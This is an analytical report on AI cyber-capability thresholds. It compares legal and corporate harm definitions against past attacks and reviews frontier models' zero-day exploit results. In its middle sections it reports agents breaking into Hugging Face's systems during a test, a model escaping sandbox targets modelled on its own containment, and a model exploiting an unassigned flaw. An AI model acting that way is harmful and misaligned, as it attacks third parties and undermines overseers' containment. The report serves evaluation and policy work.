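At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that connect each site's substation to the grid operator. In some cases they also damaged protective devices or erased the computers that staff use to monitor the equipment. The operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

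The large heat plant came closer to a serious loss of data. The attackers had stolen sensitive information and gained wide access to its network long before they tried to erase its machines. Suspicious activity went back to the spring, although investigators could not confirm that the same group was behind all of it. On the day of the attempted erasure, the plant's security software detected and blocked the malware.

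In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on another heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use, interrupting the combined production of heat and electricity. They also damaged one controller beyond repair and locked staff out of other equipment. For the previous seven months, the public record had suggested that the incident did not interrupt any energy production.

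The plant's operators began the recovery while the intruder was still in the network. They restored the controllers from backups and soon had the plant running again, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company at first blamed the shutdown on a mistake by contractors doing maintenance that day, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, and needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

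CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the incident the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos attribute the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

The attackers destroyed equipment and stopped part of a power plant, but the public would not have noticed any loss. Whether the Polish attack meets Microsoft's wording, "highly disruptive or destructive", depends on what "highly" modifies. If it modifies only "disruptive", the attack easily qualifies because it destroyed equipment. If it modifies both words, which seems the more natural reading, the answer depends on whether ruining dozens of controllers counts as highly destructive.

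How to classify the Polish attack also depends on whether to count harm that luck and good defence prevented. A threshold for AI models concerns what an attacker could do with a model's help, and the Polish attackers clearly could have done more. An evaluator should therefore consider the harm such an attack could plausibly cause across many attempts. By that standard, the Polish attack belongs among the highly destructive ones, even though it did almost no harm to the public that morning.

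### Levels of harm in frameworks and laws

Microsoft gives no figure for how much harm makes an attack "highly" disruptive or destructive. Others give figures for the harm they are trying to prevent, but these differ widely.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the highest bar. It covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also deal with many lesser harms. The company uses this bar to decide which dangers to track, not to classify a model as High or Critical. Those capability thresholds are supposed to mark the point at which a model meaningfully raises the risk of harm on that scale.

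OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its legal-compliance document, sets a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's two financial thresholds differ by a factor of 200. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and says the older one reflects its evolving approach to the most serious dangers.

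The lower figures come from *California SB 53* (2025), also known as the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's summary mentions only deaths, so it is narrower than the law on that point.

California's definition also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition that matters more than the amounts. A novice who attacked a city's water supply under a model's step-by-step guidance would be supervising the attack, however badly, so the harm would probably fall outside this part of the definition even if hundreds of people died. Microsoft's High level describes exactly this kind of novice. OpenAI's summary omits the condition,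 which makes its own definition wider than the law requires.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and amounts, and specifies that a fall in share value does not count as damage. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

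Both states lowered the casualty threshold during drafting. An earlier version of the California bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, set it at more than 100 people, and the New York State Legislature's original wording set it at 100 or more. Both states settled on more than 50. The $1 billion threshold hardly changed, but both states replaced "rights in money or property" with "property", which may make it harder to count lost income.

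xAI used similar amounts in its 2025 framework. As Jackson and colleagues report, it defined a catastrophic event as one causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. At that time xAI had no capability threshold for cyberattacks at all, and relied on training its models to refuse. It had put a figure on the harm without describing the model that could cause it.

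The EU's code of practice sets no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. It describes the risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", a phrase that OpenAI repeats in its legal framework. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which triggers reporting duties, is stricter. It includes disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", and a five-day fuel shortage would be serious but not irreversible.

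| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | – |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | One incident |
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident; for a cyberattack, no meaningful human oversight |
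| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | $1 billion | For cyberattacks, terrorism against critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | – | – | Large-scale and sophisticated |
| Microsoft, High | – | – | Highly disruptive or destructive |

### The four attacks against the levels

Nobody has shown that a frontier model played a part in any of the four attacks, and none was clearly terrorism. The next table therefore ignores those conditions and compares only the size and kind of harm. The $1 billion column covers California, New York, xAI and OpenAI's legal framework, because no official account attributes more than 50 deaths to any of the attacks.

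| Attack | Microsoft's "highly disruptive or destructive" | EU's "large-scale sophisticated" | $1 billion | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Both | Yes | Yes, about $10 billion | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Highly disruptive | Large-scale, but sophistication doubtful | Probably not | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Highly disruptive | Large-scale, but sophistication doubtful | Yes, if response costs and lost business count | No |
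| Poland, 2025 | Destructive; "highly" is open to argument | Probably | Almost certainly not | No |

NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, did about a twentieth of the financial damage that OpenAI's threshold requires. The known costs of the Change Healthcare attack are less than a sixtieth of that threshold. The Colonial Pipeline attack led the news for a week and prompted new federal security rules for pipelines, but it probably doesn't meet even the lower threshold.

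OpenAI's definition can still cover attacks of this size because, unlike California's, it is not limited to a single incident. If a model enabled 10,000 attacks that each cost $20 million, the total of $200 billion would reach OpenAI's bar, although each attack would be far too small for California's. This fits OpenAI's concern with the number of attacks. But the company's bar for severe harm offers little guidance about a single attack on one region's water or power, unless thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries.

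The amounts also measure some kinds of harm better than others. Financial losses are easy to count when a large company publishes its accounts, as UnitedHealth does. A week without water in a poor town might cost very little in dollars, because the people affected have little income to lose. If nobody died, it would not register on any of the numerical scales, though most people would call it highly disruptive.

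### Whether "highly" needs a number

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for numerical thresholds. They object to words such as "meaningful" and "significant" because two people can read them differently and a company can let their meaning drift as its models improve. The word "highly" is open to the same objection. A Microsoft evaluator who took Colonial Pipeline as the minimum would rate fewer models High than one who took the Polish attack as the minimum, and outsiders could not tell which standard the evaluator had used.

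They also object to thresholds that sort models into dangerous and safe without any probabilities. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link has a probability that analysts revise as evidence comes in. The paper applies the method to phishing, but a simplified version for water supplies, in which all the figures are invented, shows how it might apply to infrastructure.

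Suppose that ten unskilled groups a year try to stop a regional water supply. Without a model, each has a 0.5% chance of getting control of the pumps. With one, the chance is 5%. If a group does get control, there is a 10% chance that the operators fail to restore the supply within a week. The expected number of week-long outages is then:

- without the model, 10 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years;
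- with the model, 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

The model adds 0.045 outages a year. A company that tolerated no more than 0.01 would know that the model exceeded its limit. If a new test showed that the chance of getting control was 8% rather than 5%, analysts could change that one figure and see how it affected the rest. The method also separates three questions that the term "highly disruptive" combines: how often people attack, how far they get, and how well the operators recover.

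The figures would be hard to obtain. No one knows how many unskilled groups attack water supplies each year, or how many more would try if a model made it easier. The recovery figure is just as uncertain. At the large Polish heat plant, the result depended on whether one security product caught the malware, and at Colonial it depended on a decision by the company's managers. Jackson and colleagues would fill such gaps with expert opinion, weighted by the experts' confidence. That is reasonable, but it reintroduces judgement, and readers may trust a precise-looking figure more than they should.

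A precise number can also be badly chosen. The change from 100 people to 50 in the two state laws was a decision about what society should tolerate, and no measurement could have settled it. OpenAI's threshold is reasonably clear, but it is so far above the costliest attack on record that no past event shows what reaching it would look like. Jackson and colleagues accept that numbers alone are not enough, and want them tied to decisions such as halting development or restricting a release.

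The case for setting a number is strongest for the severity of the harm and weakest for its probability. Microsoft could say how bad an attack must be without estimating how likely it is, and evaluators would then know what kind of attack to simulate. Dollars would be an unsuitable unit, as the example of the poor town shows. A better unit would combine how many people lose an essential service and for how long. Electricity regulators already measure power cuts this way, by counting the minutes that customers spend without supply.

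Such a measure would still give a score of zero to the attack on the Polish wind farms, because no customer lost power, and to an attack that wiped out a hospital's research data. Microsoft would need to describe destruction separately, perhaps by how long the owner would take to rebuild. A few examples might work better than a formula, such as stating that an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline counts and that a day's outage of a town's billing system does not.

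## Zero-day exploit chains: what the term covers and what models can do

An evaluator testing for Microsoft's "novel zero-day exploit chains" has to decide what counts as one. A workable definition is an exploit chain in which at least one exploit uses a zero-day and the whole sequence gives the attacker more control than any single exploit in it would.

Microsoft's phrase could also mean that every flaw in the chain is a zero-day. That reading excludes a mixed chain, such as one in which an intruder enters the small-town waterworks through an unknown flaw in its remote-access program, then becomes an administrator through a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched a year ago. The mixed chain fails if the waterworks has installed the patch. Against a fully patched target, an attacker needs a zero-day for every step that depends on a software flaw. But the mixed chain would do just as much harm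 to a utility that is years behind on its patches.

### From a mistake in the code to full control

Reports that a model has "hacked" a program can refer to very different achievements. The examples in the table come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's researchers describe a model that the company at first gave only to selected partners.

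| Step | What it establishes | What Mythos Preview did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | The code contains a mistake that might matter for security | Found thousands of flaws that Anthropic believes to be of high or critical severity |
| Triggering it | An attacker's input can reach the mistake and make the program misbehave | Crashed FFmpeg, which handles video for most large online services, through a 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit further |
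| Building an exploit | The attacker gains something useful, such as the ability to run commands | Took complete control of a FreeBSD file server over the network, without a password, through one 17-year-old flaw |
| Chaining exploits | The attacker gets past defences that would stop each exploit alone | Combined two, three or four flaws into an attack on Linux, nearly a dozen times |

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models (including OpenAI's), gives three reasons in *FrontierCyber* why finding a flaw may not lead to an attack. The owner may have set up the system so that the faulty code never runs, an attacker's input may not be able to reach it, or the flaw may not combine with anything else into a useful result. A crash shows only that input can reach the flaw.

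Epoch AI, a research group, warns against confusing finding flaws with developing exploits, and models have not improved equally at both. Carlini and colleagues gave two Anthropic models the same set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws, turned them into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. SecurityWeek later reported that Claude Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them, which Anthropic attributes to not training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. An evaluator who counted only discoveries would rate Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as almost equally dangerous.

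An exploit also has to be reliable, and chaining makes this harder. If each of four exploits works 80% of the time and their failures are independent, the chain works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). At 95% each, it works about 81% of the time. A failed attempt may crash the program and alert its owner, so an attacker may get only one try. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while one written by Mythos Preview worked almost every time.

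### Why modern defences make chains necessary

Makers of browsers and operating systems assume their code contains mistakes and try to limit what an attacker can gain from each one. According to Carlini and colleagues, a single flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it. Linux places its own code and data at random locations in memory, so an attacker who can only write does not know what the write will change. If a second flaw reveals those locations, the attacker can combine the two to gain full control.

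A browser has several layers of protection. The engine that runs a web page's code confines that code to its own area of memory. The engine runs inside a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot access the rest of the computer, and the browser itself runs under a user account with limited rights. An attacker trying to take over a computer through a web page may need a separate flaw to get past each layer.

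These defences still work against strong models. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. Its Linux chains all started from an ordinary user account on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way to get that access.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that block an attack unless the attacker finds another flaw from defences that only make the attack tedious. Models can work in bulk through tedious steps that may make a person give up, so Carlini and colleagues expect the second kind of defence to become much weaker. They expect defences of the first kind, such as placing code at random locations in memory, to remain useful.

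The FreeBSD attack in the table needed no chain, because the protections that would normally have stopped it did not apply to that part of the code. A single exploit like this is more dangerous than many chains, since it works remotely and gives complete control. Microsoft's example would not cover it, though the catch-all that follows would. The length of a chain depends as much on the target's defences as on the attacker's skill, so it would be a mistake to rate a model by how many flaws it can link.

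### Which part has to be novel

The word "novel" in Microsoft's phrase could describe the flaw, the combination or the method.

Requiring the flaw to be new adds only a little to "zero-day", because people other than the software's developer may already know about a zero-day. An intelligence service may have used one for years without telling the developer, and a model that copied a leaked exploit for it would be using a zero-day without having discovered anything. Requiring a new combination of flaws also adds little, because a chain that includes a newly discovered flaw is almost certain to be a new combination.

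Requiring a new method would be much stricter and would give odd results. Carlini and colleagues call the method of the FreeBSD attack "rather standard", although nobody had reported the flaw in 17 years. The unreliable browser exploits used an old, patched flaw, but their method was not public. One of the test's designers had privately discussed the same plan with another expert and dismissed it as too complex before Mythos Preview carried it out. Counting only new methods would include the exercise on the patched flaw but exclude the takeover of a file server, which would make no sense to whoever runs the server.

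It therefore makes most sense to read a threshold about harm as referring to new flaws, because even a careful owner is exposed when no patch exists. New methods matter more to defenders who rely on recognising familiar attacks.

### Tests on flaws that are already public

Tests are easiest to build around public flaws, because the designers know an attack is possible and can check automatically whether the model succeeded. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The maintainers have fixed all 41, so the model receives the source code and the patch and has to build an exploit that works on an old version. The grader checks for 16 abilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the engine and manipulating its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses.

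Cheng and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other model reached it on any of them under the same conditions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning setting the company tried. The two companies ran the test on different infrastructure and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the scores are only a rough guide to the gap between the models.

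Astra's perfect score does not show how reliable it is, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. The test also runs the browser engine without the rest of the browser, and its top tier amounts to control of roughly one tab, so the score does not cover a full browser exploit chain. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the answers in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead.

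OpenAI therefore built its own set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and used far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, which is stronger evidence for Microsoft's example than the benchmark score. Astra could not have remembered these flaws, although it may have learned general methods from older attacks on V8, as a human expert would.

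ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 898 public flaws in its original version. The model gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use them to build an exploit. With a two-hour limit and several security protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 through the intended flaw. It succeeded another 69 times through different flaws, which the official score excludes. The exclusion makes sense for measuring one skill, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.

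ExploitGym has also shown that testing can be dangerous. OpenAI has confirmed that agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running this test. For Astra's assessment, OpenAI used a newer version that keeps the test environment offline.

All these tests leave out the search for a flaw, but they still resemble many ordinary attacks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real harm comes from N-days, flaws that are public but that many owners have not yet patched. The patch itself shows an attacker where to look. In Anthropic's tests on recent patches, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos crashed Windows through 18 of 21 flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

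If an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit the day it is released, a water company is exposed until it installs the patch, much as it would be to a zero-day. Even a company that installs every patch within a month, which would normally count as well run, could be exposed for weeks.

### Tests in which the model has to find the flaw

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code in a container without internet access, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each focused on a different file. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and would let a remote attacker repeatedly crash any machine exposed to it.

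Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In one case, it wrote an exploit that chained four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, it found the flaws and built the first part of the attack alone, and researchers then worked with it to extend the chain into a web page that let an attacker write to the core of the visitor's operating system. Because the researchers helped, the second case is stronger evidence of what experts can do with the model than of what it can do alone.

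Outsiders could check little of this at the time because developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so it can later prove that it had them in April.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5, published in June, describes a model only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and did much better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The biggest improvement in exploit development therefore seems to have come with Mythos Preview, although the older tests may have become too easy to show later progress.

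OpenAI's tests of Astra include Sandbox Bench, which has 22 targets modelled on software the company uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws in these targets are zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Astra did best against programs that run other code, breaking into four of five, and worse against those that read files, breaking into five of 14.

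OpenAI also gave Astra two widely used, hardened products (a browser and the core of an operating system), along with their source code and standard research tools. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI describes the assessments as led by experts, but the experts' role was to keep the tests safe and check the results. They could not share ideas or steer the research.

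Astra had a working exploit chain for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The finished chain could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The experts' request gave Astra a small amount of human direction, because Astra had not detected the difference on its own, or at least had not corrected for it.

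Astra also broke into the operating system within 12 hours, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI's announcement says Astra combined several flaws into a chain, but the system card says it found several and used one to complete the attack. If the system card is right, the attack was a serious zero-day exploit but not a chain. This discrepancy does not affect the browser result. Both tests became part of the case for rating Astra Critical.

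**Irregular's results for Astra** are more mixed. Its FrontierCyber tests use real phones, browsers, databases and other products, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Each test has a fixed goal, such as reading the contacts on a phone, and a hidden code proves that the model reached it. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

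This seems to contradict OpenAI's findings. The two companies may have used "hardened" differently, chosen different targets, or allowed different amounts of time. OpenAI has not named the products or described their exact settings, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Until they can, the claim that "Astra can break into hardened systems" is best read as applying only to two products, each under one set of conditions.

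Models have improved quickly on this kind of work. Irregular's hardest private tasks include chaining several flaws. According to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best models scored close to zero on these tasks until the middle of 2025, then about 60% by late autumn. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* reported that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had used a publicly available model to build a three-flaw Chrome chain in six days. The chain let an attacker run code on Windows. Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's researchers are experts, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same model.

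No one was defending the targets in any of these tests. A real security team might notice the repeated crashes that come before a working exploit, although an attacker can avoid that risk by practising on a private copy. Irregular says it may add monitoring and alerts to FrontierCyber. Its separate tests of single skills suggest that this would affect the results, since Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but 52% on evading detection.

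Budgets and access affect the results too. Few beginners could pay for a thousand runs or 64 assistants working for a day, though the price is falling. Irregular estimates that a successful attack by Astra costs about a third as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published benchmark scores reflect the access it gives to approved security professionals, while the ordinary version of Astra refuses much of this work. However, OpenAI regards its results as a lower bound, because more time or better instructions might raise them.

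### AI-built zero-days in real attacks

In May 2026, Google's threat analysts announced the first known case of criminals using a zero-day exploit built with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers over the web. The group planned to use it against many victims, but mistakes in setting up the attack probably interfered. Google notified the tool's developer, which released a patch.

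Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* quotes Google's more cautious wording, an exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". Google also thought it unlikely that the group had used Mythos. The exploit's code is good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The exploit removed one check in one program, so it was not a chain.

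A closer match to Microsoft's example came in the autumn. The victim was DIVD, a Dutch organisation whose volunteers find security flaws and warn the owners of affected systems. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, reports that an AI agent combined two zero-days in Zammad, a help-desk program, to gain full control of a server, then stole data and moved on to other services. The attack took seconds, which is too little time to discover two unknown flaws, so the exploits must have been ready beforehand. We therefore know that an agent used a zero-day chain against a real victim, but not who or what prepared it.

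In November, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) described agents that exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging program after a day of failed attempts to break in. The agents ran on Cairn, a free tool that anyone can download, intended for authorised security testing. Their persistence matters as much as their skill here, because a human intruder might have moved on to an easier target.

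Attackers can benefit from automation without zero-days. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) reports on another system that wrote and launched its own exploits, but for flaws that already had patches. An evaluator who looked only for zero-days would miss this system, even though it attacked real organisations without human help. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting such systems to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

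### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The usual vocabulary does not fit this discovery. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

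The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that British authorities consider the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Bloomingbit (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

A zero-day is normally a mistake in a particular program. In April, Mythos Preview found such mistakes in popular cryptography libraries, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms badly. Some would have let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages, but the developers could fix them with a patch. A mathematical weakness is in the algorithm itself, so a program can follow the standard perfectly and still be exposed. To fix it, every product that relies on the algorithm has to switch to another one, and systems that communicate with each other have to agree on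 the replacement.

These weaknesses meet one half of the definition of a zero-day but not the other. The companies told the American government before the announcement, so at least some of the people who could organise a remedy know about the weaknesses, and in that respect they are no longer zero-days. But most owners do not know which algorithms to replace, and no ordinary patch exists, so in practice they are as exposed as they would be to a zero-day, and may stay exposed for much longer. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, do not plan to complete their own move to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

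A weakness, like a flaw in a program, is also not yet an exploit. An attack that cut the computing time from a billion years to a thousand would be a major mathematical result, but it would still be too slow to harm anyone. The companies say there is no immediate threat, which suggests that their findings are still some way from a practical attack, but outsiders can't judge how far without details.

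If someone made the attack practical, it could become part of a chain. For example, an attacker who could forge a software company's digital signature could disguise malware as a genuine update, much as NotPetya arrived in an update for accounting software. An attacker who could only read encrypted messages would be spying, which Microsoft's High level does not clearly cover. Some of that damage could not be undone, because once the attack worked, a spy could read messages recorded years earlier.

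Microsoft's example therefore fits the discovery poorly, even though the discovery is as novel as anything a model has found. An evaluator would have to use the catch-all for other techniques, then decide whether an attacker with low or moderate skill could use the discovery. At present, such an attacker probably could not. A better threshold would refer to newly discovered weaknesses that owners cannot quickly fix, whether in a program or in the mathematics behind it.

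### From access to an interrupted service

Suppose a clerk at a waterworks opens a web page containing a chain like Astra's. The attacker can then run commands on the clerk's computer and might gain administrator rights with a further exploit. The water is still running because the attacker has not yet moved from the office network to the treatment works or tampered with the pumps. None of the browser or operating-system tests covers those stages, and attacks on industrial equipment require different knowledge.

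Records of actual misuse suggest that attackers, too, have mostly used AI for the earlier work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. On average, those 54 scored higher for risk than the rest. The figures predate Mythos Preview's release and cover only people Anthropic caught, so they may understate what skilled attackers now do.

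The most dangerous group that Guru and colleagues describe got further, using Claude to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude did much of the work inside the victims' networks. The group's goal was espionage, though, and it stole data rather than interrupting a service.

Attackers can sometimes interrupt a service without controlling the machines that run it. The old OpenBSD flaw could let an attacker crash machines repeatedly, and if a hospital's network depended on those machines, the crashes would interrupt it. Colonial Pipeline's managers stopped the fuel themselves after criminals had locked only the office computers. An evaluator who sees a model build a zero-day chain therefore has to ask what depends on the machine the model can reach, and how the machine's owner would respond to discovering an intruder.

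## Complex malware and physical effects

No framework defines "complex malware", Microsoft's other example of High-level help, so evaluators need a working definition. They could reasonably call malware complex if it has a functioning payload (the part that does the harm) and at least two of three other features: it conceals itself, it spreads, and it can be controlled remotely.

| Program | Concealment | Spread | Remote control | Payload | Complex? |
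|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple wiper | No | No | No | Erases files | No |
| Ordinary ransomware | Some | Usually by hand | Sometimes | Locks files | Borderline |
| NotPetya | Arrived as a software update, then posed as ransomware | Automatic | Not needed once released | Scrambled data for good | Yes |
| Industroyer, made for power grids | Yes | By hand | Yes | Opened circuit breakers | Yes |

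Ransomware is hard to classify. In many attacks, criminals break in and move through the network themselves, and use the ransomware only at the end to lock the files. The ransomware alone would often not meet the definition, but the gang's full set of tools would. A threshold for what a person can do with a model's help is better applied to the full set, because splitting the tools across several files does not reduce the harm to the victim.

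The number of parts in a piece of malware is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A simple wiper that an intruder runs on every computer in a hospital can do more damage than an elaborate program on one laptop. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. FrostyGoop, the malware that analysts linked to the attack, did little more than send commands to industrial controllers. It would not count as complex, but its makers knew how to communicate with the equipment.

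### What Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton required

Researchers have found only a few malicious programs designed to interfere with industrial equipment. The three best documented came from governments or from groups that Western officials link to governments.

**Stuxnet**, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The malware ran the centrifuges at harmful speeds while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

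The security firm Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting managers and testers. Roel Schouwenberg, then at Kaspersky, another security firm, thought it took ten people two or three years. These estimates range from 2.5 to 30 person-years and mostly cover the programming. The builders also needed detailed intelligence about one secret plant and somewhere to test the malware. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges of the type used there.

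The malware **Industroyer** cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour in December 2016. It could communicate with grid equipment in several industry protocols, and ESET, which analysed it, thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested it without such specialised equipment. Joe Slowik, an industrial-security analyst, argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to do much more. They also tried to disable devices that protect the grid from damage, so that engineers would restore the power without that protection, but mistakes in the code made this fail.

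No published estimate of the Industroyer team's size is comparable to those for Stuxnet. The American charges against six Russian officers over NotPetya also cover the Industroyer attack, but the six are accused of several campaigns and may have had help.

The **Triton** malware targeted the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Such a system is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. If an attacker disables it, a later malfunction could cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. Triton instead caused the safety system to shut the plant down, apparently by accident. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation that followed exposed the intruders.

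FireEye, the security firm that investigated, found that the attackers spent almost a year in the company's networks before reaching the computer used to program the safety system. They deployed Triton soon afterwards, so FireEye concluded that they had already built and tested it, using hardware and software that are not widely available. The US government has linked the attack to a Russian state research institute.

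| | Knowledge of the process | Matching equipment and testing | Safety systems | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | How the centrifuges at one plant fail | Reported rehearsal on the same type of centrifuge | An early version interfered with the centrifuges' protection | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges destroyed |
| Industroyer | How a substation works and how engineers restore power | Probably, though part of the code failed | Tried to disable protective devices and failed | About an hour without power in part of Kyiv |
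| Triton | How one make of safety controller works | Probably, though the plant shut down by accident | Was itself the attack on the safety system | Unplanned shutdowns, no injuries |

Two of these attacks probably achieved much less than their makers wanted, despite state resources and long preparation. Code that works on a test bench can still fail in a plant whose equipment differs slightly in version or configuration, and the attacker may get only one attempt.

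Preparation times were already falling before AI could help much. In October 2022, the Russian group behind Industroyer attacked a Ukrainian substation. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the group may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. The attackers relied largely on software already present at the site. An evaluator who used Stuxnet as the baseline would therefore overestimate how much a model helps.

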